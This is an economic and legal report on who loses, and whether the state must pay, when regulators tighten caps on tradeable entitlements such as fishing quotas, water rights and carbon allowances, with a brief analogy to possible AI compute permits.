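# Compensation and stranded investment when regulators cut capped entitlements, from water and fishing rights to AI compute

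## What does a holder lose when a cap is tightened?

Under cap and trade, a government sets a cap on the total amount of an activity in a given period and divides that amount into rights that people can buy and sell. Governments have applied it to sea fishing, irrigation water, air pollution and building on sensitive land. The rights have many names, including quota, allowance, permit and licence, and this report calls them all entitlements.

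Regulators often find that they set the first cap too high. The fish stock turns out to be smaller than estimated, or the pollutant more harmful, and they tighten the cap. Holders may have borrowed to buy their entitlements, or bought boats and pumps to use them, and they ask who will pay for what they lose. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would ration computing power or license the most capable models in a similar way, and would raise the same question, although no market in such permits exists yet. It helps to work out what holders lose before deciding who should pay, because a holder who loses a fifth of an entitlement sometimes ends up richer.

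### How the system works

Suppose a regulator caps the catch of some fish at 1,000 tonnes a year. It can divide this total into fixed quantities or shares. A fixed-quantity entitlement gives its holder a stated amount, such as 100 tonnes a year, whatever the cap. A share entitlement gives a percentage of the cap, so a 10% share allows 100 tonnes this year and 80 tonnes if the cap falls to 800. The National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999), a study of American fishing quotas, found that fishery managers normally use shares, while air pollution programmes normally use fixed quantities, in tons. Western Australia's Department of Fisheries, for instance, divides each year's commercial rock lobster catch among licence holders by the number of units they hold in each of three zones.

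The choice between fixed amounts and shares matters most when the original estimate was wrong. Officials allocated the Colorado River's water in acre-feet, not percentages, and relied on average flows from a run of El Niño years. In normal and dry years the river could not satisfy all the rights, and the National Research Council recounts that fixing this took a long and costly renegotiation. New Zealand first issued its fishing quotas as tonnages and later changed them to shares.

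Regulators usually allocate the first entitlements by grandfathering, which means giving them free to existing users, generally in proportion to past use. In *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*, Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2010) knew of only four cases in which a government had mainly used auctions to allocate tradeable fishing quotas, and Russia and Estonia had already abandoned theirs. Auctions are more common for emissions. The European Union sold 589 million carbon allowances in 2025 and gave away 492 million, according to *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), the annual review by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA.

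Holders then trade their entitlements. A boat owner who can land a tonne of fish for $400 and sell it for $500 will pay up to $100 for the right to land it, and if the cap keeps the catch below what boats would otherwise take, a holder selling that right will ask for the $100. Economists use the term scarcity rent for the value an entitlement has because the cap keeps supply below demand. The cap does not create the whole price of a quota, however. Anderson and colleagues argue that much of a fishery's value comes from the skill, exploration and new methods of the people who work it.

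### Ways to cut

When entitlements are shares of a total, the regulator can lower the total without cancelling any of them, and every holder's quantity falls in proportion. When they are fixed quantities, the regulator has to cancel some, issue fewer in the next round, or require more of them for each unit of use. For example, if a factory must surrender 1.25 allowances for every tonne it emits, 1,000 allowances cover only 800 tonnes.

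Other cuts leave the number of entitlements unchanged. Span's 2000 Yale Law Journal note, *Of TEAs and Takings*, lists shorter fishing seasons, compulsory pollution-control equipment and new land-use restrictions, all of which make an entitlement less useful. A regulator can also shorten the term of entitlements or end the programme. A shorter term can cost holders a great deal even if it doesn't reduce their quantity this year. At a discount rate of 5%, an entitlement that yields $10,000 a year for 20 years is worth about $125,000 today. Cutting the term to 10 years reduces that to about $77,000.

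Span adds a fishing case that looks like a tighter cap to the holder, although the total allowed catch stays the same. An indigenous people might establish a treaty right to 30% of the catch, and the regulator might reduce everyone else's percentage to make room.

### A cut in quantity is not an equal cut in value

Write *s* for a holder's share, *Q* for the cap and *p(Q)* for the price of using one unit of entitlement for one year, which depends on how many units exist. The annual value of the holding is

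*V = s × p(Q) × Q*

A lower cap reduces *Q* and normally raises *p*. Which effect is larger depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity that users want falls when the price rises by 1%. If *e* is that elasticity, taken as a positive number, the effect of a small change in the cap is

*dV/dQ = s × p × (1 − 1/e)*

Tightening the cap lowers the value of a holding when demand is elastic (*e* above 1, so the bracket is positive) and raises it when demand is inelastic (*e* below 1, so the bracket is negative).

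A holder with 10% of a 1,000-unit cap has 100 units, and keeps 80 if the regulator lowers the cap to 800. After this 20% cut, the price must rise by 25% for the holding to keep its value. If demand is *p = 150 − 0.05Q*, where *p* is the annual price per unit and *Q* is the cap, the price rises by only 10%, from $100 to $110, and the value of the holding falls by 12%, from $10,000 a year to $8,800. If demand is instead *p = 400 − 0.3Q*, the price rises by 60%, from $100 to $160, and the value of the holding rises from $10,000 to $12,800. The elasticity of demand at the old cap is 2 in the first example and one third in the second.

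Tightening the cap raises the value of the holding only up to a point. With *p = 400 − 0.3Q*, the holding is worth the most, about $13,300, at a cap of roughly 667. Further cuts reduce its value, and once the cap is below 333 the holder is worse off than at the start.

It also matters whose units disappear. The table follows the same 10% holder, who starts with $10,000 a year, through four changes.

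| Change | Value if *p = 150 − 0.05Q* | Value if *p = 400 − 0.3Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Cap falls to 800 and all holders lose a fifth of their units | $8,800 | $12,800 |
| Users must surrender 1.25 entitlements per unit of use | $8,800 | $12,800 |
| Cap stays at 1,000 and a fifth of the holder's share goes to someone else | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Cap falls to 800 because the state buys 200 units from other holders | $11,000 | $16,000 |

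Requiring more entitlements per unit of use has the same effect as cutting everyone's quantity, because each entitlement covers less use but the right to each unit of use costs more. Reallocation is worst for the holder under both curves, because the total supply doesn't shrink and so no price rise offsets the loss. A state purchase from others is best, because the holder keeps every unit and the price rises. Span suggests that any payment for cancelled entitlements might be reduced by the rise in value of those the holder keeps. In the first row, the holder would receive $2,000 for the 20 lost units, less $800 for the $10 rise on the other 80, or $1,200. Under the steeper curve, the deduction would be $4,800, so the holder would receive nothing.

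It is hard to say how often demand is inelastic enough for holders to gain when a cap is tightened. *Price elasticity of water allocations demand in the Goulburn–Murray Irrigation District*, by Wheeler, Bjornlund and colleagues, examines a market in which Australian irrigators buy and sell water for a single season. Demand looked highly elastic in the bids irrigators submitted between 2001 and 2007, but inelastic in the average monthly prices they paid between 1997 and 2007. The bids imply that a holder loses when the total shrinks, while the prices imply that the holder gains, even though both come from the same district and much of the same period.

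European carbon allowances give a rough example of value rising as supply shrinks. According to ESMA, 2% fewer allowances were sold at auction in 2025, but revenue rose by 11% to €43 billion because the average price rose by 13%. ESMA attributes the higher prices mainly to expectations of a tighter cap and smaller auctions to come. These figures are not a clean measure of elasticity, because the price also responded to other events. Early in 2025 it fell by 26% in two months on tariff news and a worse economic outlook, then recovered. Holders can also lose money without a cut. Between January and March 2026 the price fell by 29%, from €90 to €64, while traders differed in their expectations of a coming review of the scheme and energy prices climbed.

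Holders' behaviour is also evidence that a smaller total is not always bad for them, since Western Australia's lobster fishers have often pressed for one. Rogers, de Lestang and colleagues (2016), in *Establishing a low risk incremental approach for setting TACCs*, found most licence holders and processors cautious about raising the catch even as the stock recovered. Fels (2025), in *Understanding the economics and markets of the Western Rock Lobster industry*, records that in 2024 the industry's own body used a model of the fishery's profits and a new stock assessment to support a lower recommended catch for the 2024–25 season. Price is only part of the reason. When fishers leave more lobsters in the water, each pot catches more and each kilogram costs less to land, so the value of a unit can rise even if the market price of lobster does not. Rogers and his colleagues complained in 2016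 that nobody had properly researched how changes in the catch affect the industry's total profits.

Holders can also lose when a cap is raised. In late 2018, Western Australia's government announced a plan to raise the annual lobster harvest by 1,700 tonnes and keep 1,385 tonnes of the increase for itself. Fishers would have had at least as many tonnes as before, but they would have faced a large new seller in the market. *Australian lobster harvesters rally against state plan to seize part of fishery* (Undercurrent News, 2019) reports their campaign against the plan. The state's fisheries minister later complained that the industry had walked away from a revised deal, according to *No agreement to increase domestic lobster supplies for WA* (Food & Beverage Industry News).

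### The owner of the boat

So far the holder has owned only an entitlement. Most users also own equipment, and many rent the entitlements they use. A boat owner with no quota of her own, for example, might lease 100 units every year. Each unit earns her $130 after fuel, bait and crew, and costs $100 to lease, so she has $3,000 a year left to pay for the boat. When the cap falls to 800 under the flatter demand curve, the lease price rises to $110 and she has $2,000 left. Under the steeper curve, the price rises to $160, which is more than a unit earns her, so she leases none and goes out of business, while the quota holder gains $2,800 a year from the same cut.

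This assumes that her earnings per unit stay the same. If fish sell for more or become easier to catch as the total falls, she will earn more on each unit, but so will the boats she bids against, and the lease price will rise by most of the extra earnings. A company that owned AI chips and had to rent permits to run them would be in her position if a government capped computing power and later tightened the cap.

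An owner-operator who held the 100 units and owned the same boat would make $13,000 a year before the cut, $10,000 from the quota and $3,000 from the boat. After the cut, he would make at most $10,800 under the flatter curve. Under the steeper curve, he would do best to tie up the boat and lease out his remaining 80 units for $12,800, which is $200 a year less than he made before, even though his quota earns $2,800 more.

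The idle boat is a stranded asset, an investment that loses value before the end of its expected life because rules, markets or technology change. Caldecott's *Introduction to Special Issue* compares several definitions of the term. Accountants use it for obsolete assets that a firm must write down. American electricity regulators used "stranded costs" for the value that power plants lost when governments opened the industry to competition. The International Energy Agency applies it to investments that stop earning an economic return before the end of the life their owners assumed. Caldecott prefers a broad definition that covers any unanticipated or premature write-down. Under all of these definitions, the size of the loss depends on what else the asset can do. A trawler may keep most of its value if it can move to another fishery, an option that the owner of an orchard does not have.

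The lobster fishery went through something like this before it had tradeable catch quotas. Young lobsters had become scarce, so from the 2008–09 season the regulator limited the number of traps and the fishing periods. Reid, Caputi and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the effects of moving to maximum economic yield effort level*, estimated that cutting fishing effort by 50% to 70% would yield the highest profit over six years. The fleet shrank from 460 vessels to 294 in two years as some operators leased or sold their units to others. Yeoman (2013) reports that the industry's profit was A$13 million higher in the first season, and A$49 million higher in the second, than it would have been with all 460 boats working at the old level. Those figures are modelled totals for the fleet. More than a third of the boats had left, and operators who leased their units from someone else had none to sell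 when they left.

Tighter limits on water also affect owners and seasonal buyers differently. By the end of 2019 the Australian government had recovered about 2,100 gigalitres for the rivers of the Murray–Darling Basin, around 20% of all surface water rights there, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Economic effects of water recovery in Murray-Darling Basin*. It bought about two thirds of this from irrigators and obtained the rest mainly by paying for more efficient infrastructure. *Recovering water for the environment in the Murray-Darling*, published in The Conversation, gives a modelled estimate that this raised water prices in the southern basin by about A$72 per megalitre on average. The increase made entitlements more valuable for irrigators who kept them, but it raised bills for those who bought water every season to keep trees alive, and they had no claim on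 the payments that the sellers received.

### People who hold nothing

Some of the loss falls on people who own neither entitlements nor equipment. Deckhands lose work when a boat stops fishing, and a packing shed loses fruit when a grower sells his water and retires. Caldecott counts unemployment and lower tax income among the costs of stranded assets, alongside the owners' lost profits. These losses depend on the amount of fishing or farming, whereas the holder's loss depends on the price of the entitlement, so the two can move in opposite directions. A cut from 1,000 to 800 units reduces activity by a fifth under both demand curves, and deckhands get no share of the extra $2,800.

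The way a government recovers water also affects irrigators and the towns that depend on them. *Water recovery pushes up prices* (Country News, 2020) summarises a comparison of recovery methods by ABARES, the Australian government's agricultural economics bureau. Subsidies for better farm equipment raised water prices more than entitlement purchases did, because farmers with new equipment earned more from each megalitre and wanted more water. Improvements to off-farm infrastructure cost the government more but put less pressure on prices and made harm to the surrounding region easier to compensate. When the government later considered buying another 125, 225 or 325 gigalitres in the southern basin, ABARES's *The impacts of further water recovery* estimated changes in both water prices and the value of irrigated production. The change in production value is the more relevant measure for a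 town that depends on packing and trucking the crop.

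## When does the law require the state to pay?

Under the US Constitution, only people who owned property when the government took it can claim compensation, so a deckhand who loses his job when a boat stops fishing has no claim. Quota holders and boat owners do own something, and American courts deal with their claims in three steps. A court first decides whether the claimant had property that the Constitution protects, and then whether the government took that property or merely regulated it. If the claimant succeeds on both, the government's action is a taking, and the court decides how much the government owes.

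The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court has said this rule is meant to stop the government from making a few people bear costs that, in fairness, the public as a whole should bear. A tighter cap can appear to do this, since a small group of fishers bears the cost of a recovery of fish stocks that benefits everyone. But holders of American fishing permits have repeatedly lost at the first step of the legal test, which does not consider fairness. British judges applying European human rights law gave much more weight to how the burden was distributed, and they ruled in favor of a salmon fisherman.

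### Is the entitlement property?

In *Conti v. U.S.* (2002), the Federal Circuit upheld a trial court's decision that the government did not owe Paul Conti compensation for his swordfish permit, his boat and his drift gillnets, which entangle the fish. Conti began catching swordfish with these nets in 1979 and said this fishing came to provide all of his income. From 1986 he needed a permit, which he could not transfer and the government could revoke. The regulator set quotas from 1991, closed the fishery from December 1996 to July 1998, and banned the nets in January 1999 because they also caught turtles and whales. The trial court reasoned that Conti still had the boat and nets, and could sell them, fish elsewhere or find other uses for them.

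Conti's claim over his permit failed for different reasons. He could not sell or assign the permit or keep anyone else out of the fishery, and the government had kept the right to revoke, suspend or modify the permit. The same appeal court, the Federal Circuit, summarised these reasons in a case about peanut quotas, *Members of the Peanut Quota Holders Ass'n v. United States* (2005). It concluded from this and earlier cases that, as a general test, an entitlement is likely to be property if its holder can transfer it and exclude others from it, and if no statute rules property out.

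Tradeable entitlements do better on this test than Conti's permit did, because regulators design them for sale. Farmers could sell or lease their peanut quotas, for example, to others in the same state. The government had limited peanut growing since 1941, but by the 1990s a quota no longer restricted how much a farmer could grow and instead gave him a higher guaranteed price. In 1997 the government lent $610 a ton against quota peanuts and $132 a ton against other peanuts, and if the crop sold for less than the loan, the farmer did not have to make up the difference. In 2002 Congress abolished the system, paid holders 55 cents a pound, and limited the new support to people who shared the risk of growing the crop. Four holders who had leased out their quotas sued, arguing among other things that the payment was below market value.

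The trial court held that the quota was not property, because Congress can change or end a federal programme. The Federal Circuit held that it was property, because holders could transfer it and it was exclusive to them, but that the Constitution still did not require payment. The Federal Circuit's two conclusions are consistent if a holder's property right applies against other farmers, who must buy or lease the quota from him, but not against the government that created it.

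American courts have taken a similarly divided view of fishing quotas. Macinko and Bromley's *Property and Fisheries for the Twenty-First Century* quotes a 1998 appeal ruling, *Foss*, in which the judges had no doubt that a fishing quota was property, because people can sell, lease and inherit it, and divide it in a divorce. The case concerned a fisherman's right to fair procedure when he applied for a quota. A regulator may therefore have to give an applicant a proper hearing without having to compensate a holder whose quota it cuts.

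### Settling the matter in the statute

Congress can decide in advance whether an entitlement is property, and it has done so for fishing. Under section 1853a(b) of title 16 of the US Code, the government may revoke, limit or modify a quota share at any time, and the holder has no right to compensation. The holder also has no right to any fish before catching it. Congress took the same approach in the Clean Air Act, which provides that an allowance to emit sulphur dioxide is not a property right. In 1973, before either programme existed, the Supreme Court refused to treat permits to graze livestock on federal land as property, partly because Congress had written that they created no right or interest in the land.

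The Federal Circuit's 2023 decision in *Fishermen's Finest, Inc. v. United States* shows how much such wording matters. A group of companies with two fishing vessels had bought the licence and quota share of a third vessel and ordered a new ship. The shipyard used foreign steel, so the ship did not qualify as American-built and could not fish. Congress granted a waiver in 2018, but the same act capped the companies' combined catch in certain waters at its 2012–2017 level. The companies said this deprived them of the extra capacity they had paid for.

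The companies argued that *Conti* was out of date because, since 2007, the law had made quota shares transferable and exclusive, and had let the government revoke them only for particular reasons, such as enforcement. The court read the statute as allowing revocation in any way that did not conflict with it, and found that Congress had not promised to limit its own power. The companies had conceded that freely revocable permits would not be property, so this reading decided the case. The court did not have to decide whether a tradeable share would count as property if the statute contained no disclaimer.

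Fina and Kade (2012), in *Legal and Policy Implications of the Perception of Property Rights*, had expected holders to lose such a case, but they also explained why fishers think of quotas as their own. The fisheries agency renews quota shares unless it has revoked or changed them, an arrangement it described as "rolling conditional permanence". The law allows the agency to charge for shares through auctions, and the government may lend fishers the money to buy them for up to 25 or 30 years. A fisher with such a loan may understandably overlook the clause that lets the government cancel the shares without compensation.

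The wording of a lease can matter even when the claimant has put something of his own into the water. inversecondemnation's *Aw Shucks, CAFED Agrees That Oysters Destroyed by Govt Aren't Private Property* (2026) describes a claim by growers who had planted oysters on submerged land leased from Louisiana. The trial court first ruled that the oysters had every essential feature of property under state law. After further argument, it decided that the question depended on whether the leases prohibited suit, and dismissed the case. The Federal Circuit agreed in May 2026.

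Another argument against compensation for fishing quotas does not depend on how the quotas were drafted. Under the public trust doctrine, which goes back to Roman law, the government holds the fish in the sea for the public and cannot give up control of them. The National Research Council concluded that quotas must therefore remain open to change, and thought the doctrine strengthened the case for changing them without payment. Few courts have considered whether the doctrine binds the federal government as it binds the states, and Fina and Kade note that none had directly applied it to federal waters. Even if it applies, it is a better reason for keeping the power to cut quotas than for refusing to pay. The Council notes that a state that takes back control of trust resources may still be liable for breaking a valid contract.

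### Has the government taken it, or only regulated it?

A boat owner might instead seek compensation for her boat, which she clearly owns. American Pelagic, a company with one ship, made such a claim after Congress barred the ship from American waters.

In the mid-1990s American officials thought the country was catching too little Atlantic mackerel. The regulator set an allowable catch of 1.178 million tonnes for 1997, and boats landed 15,406 tonnes. The regional fishery council wrote in 1996 that the east coast lacked the large vessels it needed to compete abroad. American Pelagic invested nearly $40 million in a 369-foot freezer trawler, the *Atlantic Star*, and obtained permits for it in 1997. Opponents feared that a ship of that size would harm the fishery. Late that year Congress added a clause to a spending act that cancelled the ship's permits and barred new ones. The clause affected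 no other vessel at the time. The company tried operating the ship in the Baltic and then Mauritania, lost money, and sold it in July 1999.

In *American Pelagic Fishing Company, L.P. v. United States* (2004), the Federal Circuit reversed a $37.3 million award to the owner of a fishing vessel, and the company received nothing. The trial court had held that a vessel's owner has a right to fish with it, subject to regulation, and that Congress had taken that right. The Department of Justice summarised the Federal Circuit's reasoning in *American Pelagic v. United States*, a brief opposing a further appeal. The United States had asserted control over fishing within 200 miles of its coast long before the company bought the ship, so, on this reasoning, owning the ship never included the right to catch those fish.

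This defeats most claims for fishing boats stranded by a lower cap in American federal waters, but it applies less strongly to land. The government's lawyers accepted that refusing someone permission to use his own land raises very different issues, because his title normally includes a right to use it. A farmer with a well or a company with a factory is therefore better placed to claim than a trawler owner, at least for the land itself.

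The appeal judges stopped at the first step, so they did not decide whether Congress's actions amounted to a taking of the ship. The trial judge had considered that question, using tests that matter to any claimant who can establish a property right.

The clearest takings are physical. In *Horne v. USDA* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that the government took raisin growers' property when it made them set aside part of their crop as a condition of taking part in the market. The government had to pay even though the growers kept an interest in some of the raisins' value. A regulator who lowers a cap rarely seizes anything this way. Demanding part of a catch already on the dock would come closer, and the disclaimer in the fishing statute would help the regulator less there, because its clause about ownership of fish applies only until someone catches them.

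Regulation can also be a taking when the state seizes nothing. Under the total-loss rule, which the Supreme Court set out in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* in 1992, a landowner who has to give up all economically beneficial use of his land has generally suffered a taking, unless the law already barred that use when he acquired the land. A cut that leaves some value is not a total loss. In the same opinion, the Court warned that owners of goods should expect that new regulation might make their goods worthless, at least if the only productive use of those goods is sale or manufacture for sale. The Department of Justice relied on this passage against American Pelagic, but it fits a trawler rather badly, since a trawler's productive use is fishing rather than sale.

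When a loss is less than total, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court upheld New York's rules for preserving historic buildings. The factors are the economic impact on the claimant, how much the rule interferes with distinct investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. The trial court and the government's lawyers applied all three to the *Atlantic Star* and disagreed on each.

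| Factor | Trial court | Department of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Economic impact | The ship had no commercially viable use left | The company sold the ship at a profit |
| Investment-backed expectations | The company reasonably expected to fish for mackerel | The permits were revocable, and the company had insured against this kind of action |
| Character of the action | Retroactive, and aimed at one company | A limit on one use in one area, with no physical invasion |

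The table makes both sides' evidence look clearer than it is. Two of the company's own partners bought the ship, so the sale price is weaker evidence of what a stranger would have paid. The insurance suggests that the company saw the risk. But officials had encouraged investment, and in 1994 the regulator had withdrawn a formal notice warning newcomers to the mackerel fishery that they might lose access if it later limited entry. The Department of Justice replied that none of this amounted to a binding promise.

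Most holders of share entitlements would find the first factor hard to satisfy. If demand is inelastic, a cut shared by all holders can leave them richer, so they would have no loss to claim. Even the 12% loss in the earlier example with elastic demand is far less severe than being left with a ship that has no viable use. The boat owner who leased her quota could lose her whole business under the same cut, but she would first have to show that she had a right to fish.

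### How much would be due?

The usual measure of just compensation is market value, which can be hard to determine for an asset that is rarely traded. The trial court in *American Pelagic* set out to award the ship's fair rental value for the 20 months between the first spending act and the sale. No market existed for renting such a ship off the American east coast, so the court used the net revenue the company could have expected from fishing there. The award nearly equaled the company's investment in the ship. In its original complaint, the company had asked for about $10 million a year. The Federal Circuit did not rule on the amount because it found that no compensation was due.

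The government also objected to the method. A ship's rental value for fishing in American waters depends on having a permit, and the Supreme Court has held that the government need not pay for value that comes from its own revocable permission. For example, when the government compulsorily buys a ranch, it need not pay for the value added by the owner's permit to graze cattle on neighboring federal land. The Court reasoned that the government could have removed that value by revoking the permit.

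Even if a court accepted that an entitlement was property, this reasoning could exclude much of its price from compensation. If the government may raise or lower the cap as it chooses, it can remove the scarcity rent without paying for it. A holder who paid $100 for a unit would have bought an asset whose value the government had never promised to maintain.

### A catch limit that did require payment

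European human rights law defines property more broadly. Under Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, everyone has a right to the peaceful enjoyment of their "possessions". The state may deprive people of possessions only in the public interest and according to law, but it may control the use of possessions in the general interest. It normally has to pay compensation for deprivation but not for control, even when control causes serious financial loss. Control must still strike a fair balance between the community and the individual, and a measure fails that test if it makes someone bear a disproportionate and excessive burden.

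The leading British case on a cut to fishing rights is the UK Supreme Court's *R v Environment Agency* (2018), usually known as *Mott*. Mr Mott and a co-tenant leased a fishery on the Severn Estuary where, under a certificate from 1866, they could trap salmon in 650 conical baskets called putchers. Mott had fished there full-time since 1979 and said he caught about 600 salmon a year, worth about £100 each.

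The Environment Agency wanted to protect salmon returning to rivers such as the Wye, and at first it paid the tenants not to fish. They received £30,000 in 2004, the same in 2010 and £35,000 in 2011, but the two sides could not agree a price for stopping permanently. From 2011 a change in the law let the Agency limit catches at historic fisheries of this kind. In April 2012 it told Mott that it intended to set a limit of 30 fish without compensation, and it served the formal notice on 1 June, the first day of the season. On his figures, a full catch would bring in £3,000 instead of £60,000. The limits for the next two years were 23 and 24 fish.

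The trial judge found that the science did not support the limits. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that the Agency had used its powers properly, which left only compensation in dispute at the Supreme Court. The Agency argued that it had only controlled the use of the fishery, and that paying people whose activities damaged the environment would contradict the principle that the polluter pays. Lord Carnwath, writing for all five judges, accepted that environmental protection deserved special weight but held that a fair balance was still required. He declined to classify the limits as either control or deprivation. They were close to deprivation, however, because they had removed at least 95% of the benefit of Mott's right.

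Besides being severe, the limits affected some fisheries much more than others. The Agency had set the same limit for every fishery, based on the average catch of the least productive one. Some of the others used 50 baskets or fewer, as a hobby according to Mott, and a limit of 30 fish hardly affected them, but Mott lost his living. The Agency had not considered his livelihood, and without compensation the limits were unlawful.

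Lord Carnwath compared Mott's case with two other European cases. In *Posti v Finland*, two fishermen who leased their fishing rights from the state challenged limits meant to protect stocks. They lost, partly because they could still fish and had received compensation for their losses. In *Pindstrup Mosebrug v Denmark*, a company that could no longer extract peat from a rare bog received no compensation and also lost. It had not invested in production facilities for that bog, and it had plenty of peat elsewhere. Mott had no compensation and no other fishery, and his lease barred him from transferring the right to anyone outside his family.

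An American court would probably have stopped much earlier, at the question of whether Mott's annual licence was property, because it closely resembles Conti's permit. In Britain the Agency accepted that the lease was a possession, so the judges could go on to ask how heavy the burden was and who bore it. American Pelagic and Fishermen's Finest had also complained that Congress singled them out. In Fishermen's Finest, the Federal Circuit said that being singled out might help to show that the government had taken property, but not that the claimant had any property to take. Timing also helps to distinguish Mott from American Pelagic, because his right was far older than the power to limit his catch, while American Pelagic bought the *Atlantic Star* some 20 years after Congress had claimed control of the fish.

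Lord Carnwath called the case exceptional, and wrote that the Convention gives people no general expectation of compensation when environmental controls harm them. He added that courts should defer to authorities that have properly considered the balance. Most cuts to share entitlements would be easier to defend, because every holder loses the same proportion and no one loses their livelihood to preserve someone else's leisure activity. *Mott* leaves open whether a 95% cut shared equally among all holders would also require compensation.

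### What should the state promise?

In the United States, the usual legal debate is about whether the Constitution obliges Congress to pay. Span considers this misguided because even keen supporters of compensation accept that the words of the statute determine whether a tradeable allowance is constitutional property. If so, Congress decides the matter when it writes the programme. Span would ask instead whether the government should bind itself to pay by writing a guarantee into the statute, which courts would then enforce. He treats this as a matter of efficiency, fairness and practical politics.

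His premise is weaker in Europe. The Environment Agency had a statutory power to limit Mott's catch without compensation, but the courts held that doing so was unlawful. The Convention therefore sets a minimum, which is low on Lord Carnwath's account, and a European legislature can choose how much to promise above it.

Legislatures can also pay without having promised anything. Peanut quota holders had no constitutional right to compensation, but Congress gave them 55 cents a pound, equivalent to $220 a ton each year for five years. This yearly amount was less than half the $478-a-ton gap between the two loan rates, though the gap is only a rough guide to what a quota was worth.

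## Does a promise of compensation improve decisions?

Congress paid the peanut farmers after it had decided to abolish their quotas, when they had already invested. If the original statute had guaranteed compensation, farmers would have known about it when deciding what to buy or build, as would Congress when considering changes to the programme. Whether such a promise is a good idea depends partly on how it changes those decisions.

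### The investor's decision

Suppose a company is considering building a $100 million ship to catch and process fish. The ship will earn $130 million if the cap stays where it is, and nothing if the regulator cuts it. Suppose also that any cut would be justified, because the extra fishing would do more harm than the catch was worth.

If the chance of a cut is 10%, the expected return is $117 million and the company builds the ship without any promise. If the chance is 30%, the expected return is $91 million, so the company would lose $9 million on average and does not build. Not building is also the right decision for everyone else, since the ship would use $100 million of steel and labour to produce $91 million of expected value. The ship is worth building only if the chance of a cut is below about 23%.

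Suppose the government promises to replace all the earnings that a cut destroys. The company then receives $130 million either way, so it builds the ship however likely a cut is. At a 30% chance of a cut, the company's expected profit is $30 million and the public's expected bill is $39 million, so the ship produces an expected net loss of $9 million. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss.

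In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) studied compensation for land that a government might need for a public project. They found that if the government's decision does not depend on how owners use their land, paying nothing is efficient and paying in full is not. If owners can influence the decision by what they build, neither rule is generally efficient. A fishing company, for example, might hope that a regulator will hesitate to idle an expensive new fleet.

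Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended the argument to all changes in government policy. He held that uncertainty about government policy is much like other uncertainty, which governments normally leave to the market. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, uses floods as a comparison. People build less on flood-prone land when they bear their own losses. If the government covers those losses, owners keep what they earn in dry years without paying for flood damage, so they build too much.

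Paying only part of the loss does not remove the problem. If the government covered half of the ship's lost earnings, the expected return at a 30% chance of a cut would be $110.5 million, and the company would build. It would also build if promised any amount above $30 million. *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (Kaplow, 1989) shows in a formal model that government relief is inefficient even when private insurance also suffers from moral hazard.

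Kaplow also wants gains and losses treated alike, which advocates of compensation seldom propose. If holders are paid when the cap falls and keep the benefit when it rises, they gain from increases while the public covers their losses from cuts. But taking the gains away would discourage investment that turns out to be useful, so Kaplow would generally leave both gains and losses with the investor. By that reasoning, Western Australia's plan to keep most of an increase in the lobster catch needs as much justification as a promise to pay for cuts.

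Not every model predicts overinvestment. In *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, Miceli (2007) found that landowners invested the same, efficient amount under any compensation rule. In his model, the landowners authorise how much land the government acquires. Quota holders may lobby over a cap but rarely set it, so his result may not carry over to them.

### Paying for the entitlement or for the ship

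In the example, the company would be compensated for lost earnings, so it would receive money only if it had built the ship. Suppose instead that the company already owns some quota, and that the government promises $40 million for that quota if it cuts the cap, whether or not the company has a ship. The table shows the company's expected gain in millions of dollars, excluding any income from leasing the quota to others.

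| Promise | Chance of a cut | If it builds | If it does not build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 17 | 0 |
| Nothing | 30% | −9 | 0 |
| All lost earnings | 10% | 30 | 0 |
| All lost earnings | 30% | 30 | 0 |
| $40 million for the quota | 10% | 21 | 4 |
| $40 million for the quota | 30% | 3 | 12 |

With the fixed payment and a 30% chance of a cut, the company would make $3 million by building and $12 million by not building, so it does not build. The $9 million difference is the same as it was with no promise, so the payment makes the company richer without giving it any more reason to build.

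Span uses this point to set aside the moral-hazard objection for most tradeable entitlements. He imagines a fisher who is sure that the catch limit will soon fall by half, making a new boat a bad investment. She will not buy the boat even if she expects payment for her lost quota, because the payment is the same whether or not she has the boat. Kaplow similarly suggests that if flood insurance pays according to the height of the water rather than the damage, owners still gain from every precaution they take.

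The distortion returns if the payment depends on investment. The trial court in *American Pelagic* based its award on what one particular ship could have earned, and a general promise to pay on that basis would encourage people to build such ships. Span identifies another exception in programmes where firms create entitlements by investing. Under some American air pollution rules, a factory that permanently reduced its emissions below an assigned baseline received credits for the difference, which it could sell. If the government might confiscate those credits without payment, firms have less reason to install the equipment that earns them. Span proposes lowering every factory's baseline and leaving the credits alone. Factories that have done nothing must then buy credits, which benefits the firms that invested early.

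Compensation for the quota alone does not make an owner who fears a cut more willing to buy a boat, because she would still lose the boat's value. Span accepts this and says that only payment for the stranded investment itself would correct this kind of underinvestment.

He does expect a guarantee to increase trade in entitlements. If everyone knew the chance of confiscation was 20%, buyers and sellers could take 20% off the price and trade as before. Political decisions are harder to predict, and people who cannot agree on the odds may not agree on a price. But governments can also reduce this uncertainty by behaving predictably. Span cites the American surf clam fishery, whose managers gave quota holders considerable certainty by leaving the catch limit unchanged. Managers cannot leave the limit unchanged when a stock is collapsing.

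Anderson and colleagues link secure quotas more closely to investment. Fishing firms are often small and undiversified, and lenders may be unwilling to finance risky new methods, so owners rely on retained profits. If the state repeatedly takes those profits, owners have less reason to innovate and less money to do it with. The argument concerns auctions and taxes, which transfer money to the state. It applies well to a regulator who gives part of a fisher's share to someone else, but less well to a lower cap that lets the stock recover and so raises the fisher's later profits.

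### Risk and insurance

The example so far assumes that the company cares only about its average return. Kaplow considers this a fair description of large corporations with many shareholders, which bear much of the effect of regulation. It doesn't describe a family with one boat. At a 10% chance of a cut, the investment is worth making on average, but the family might refuse it because they could lose everything.

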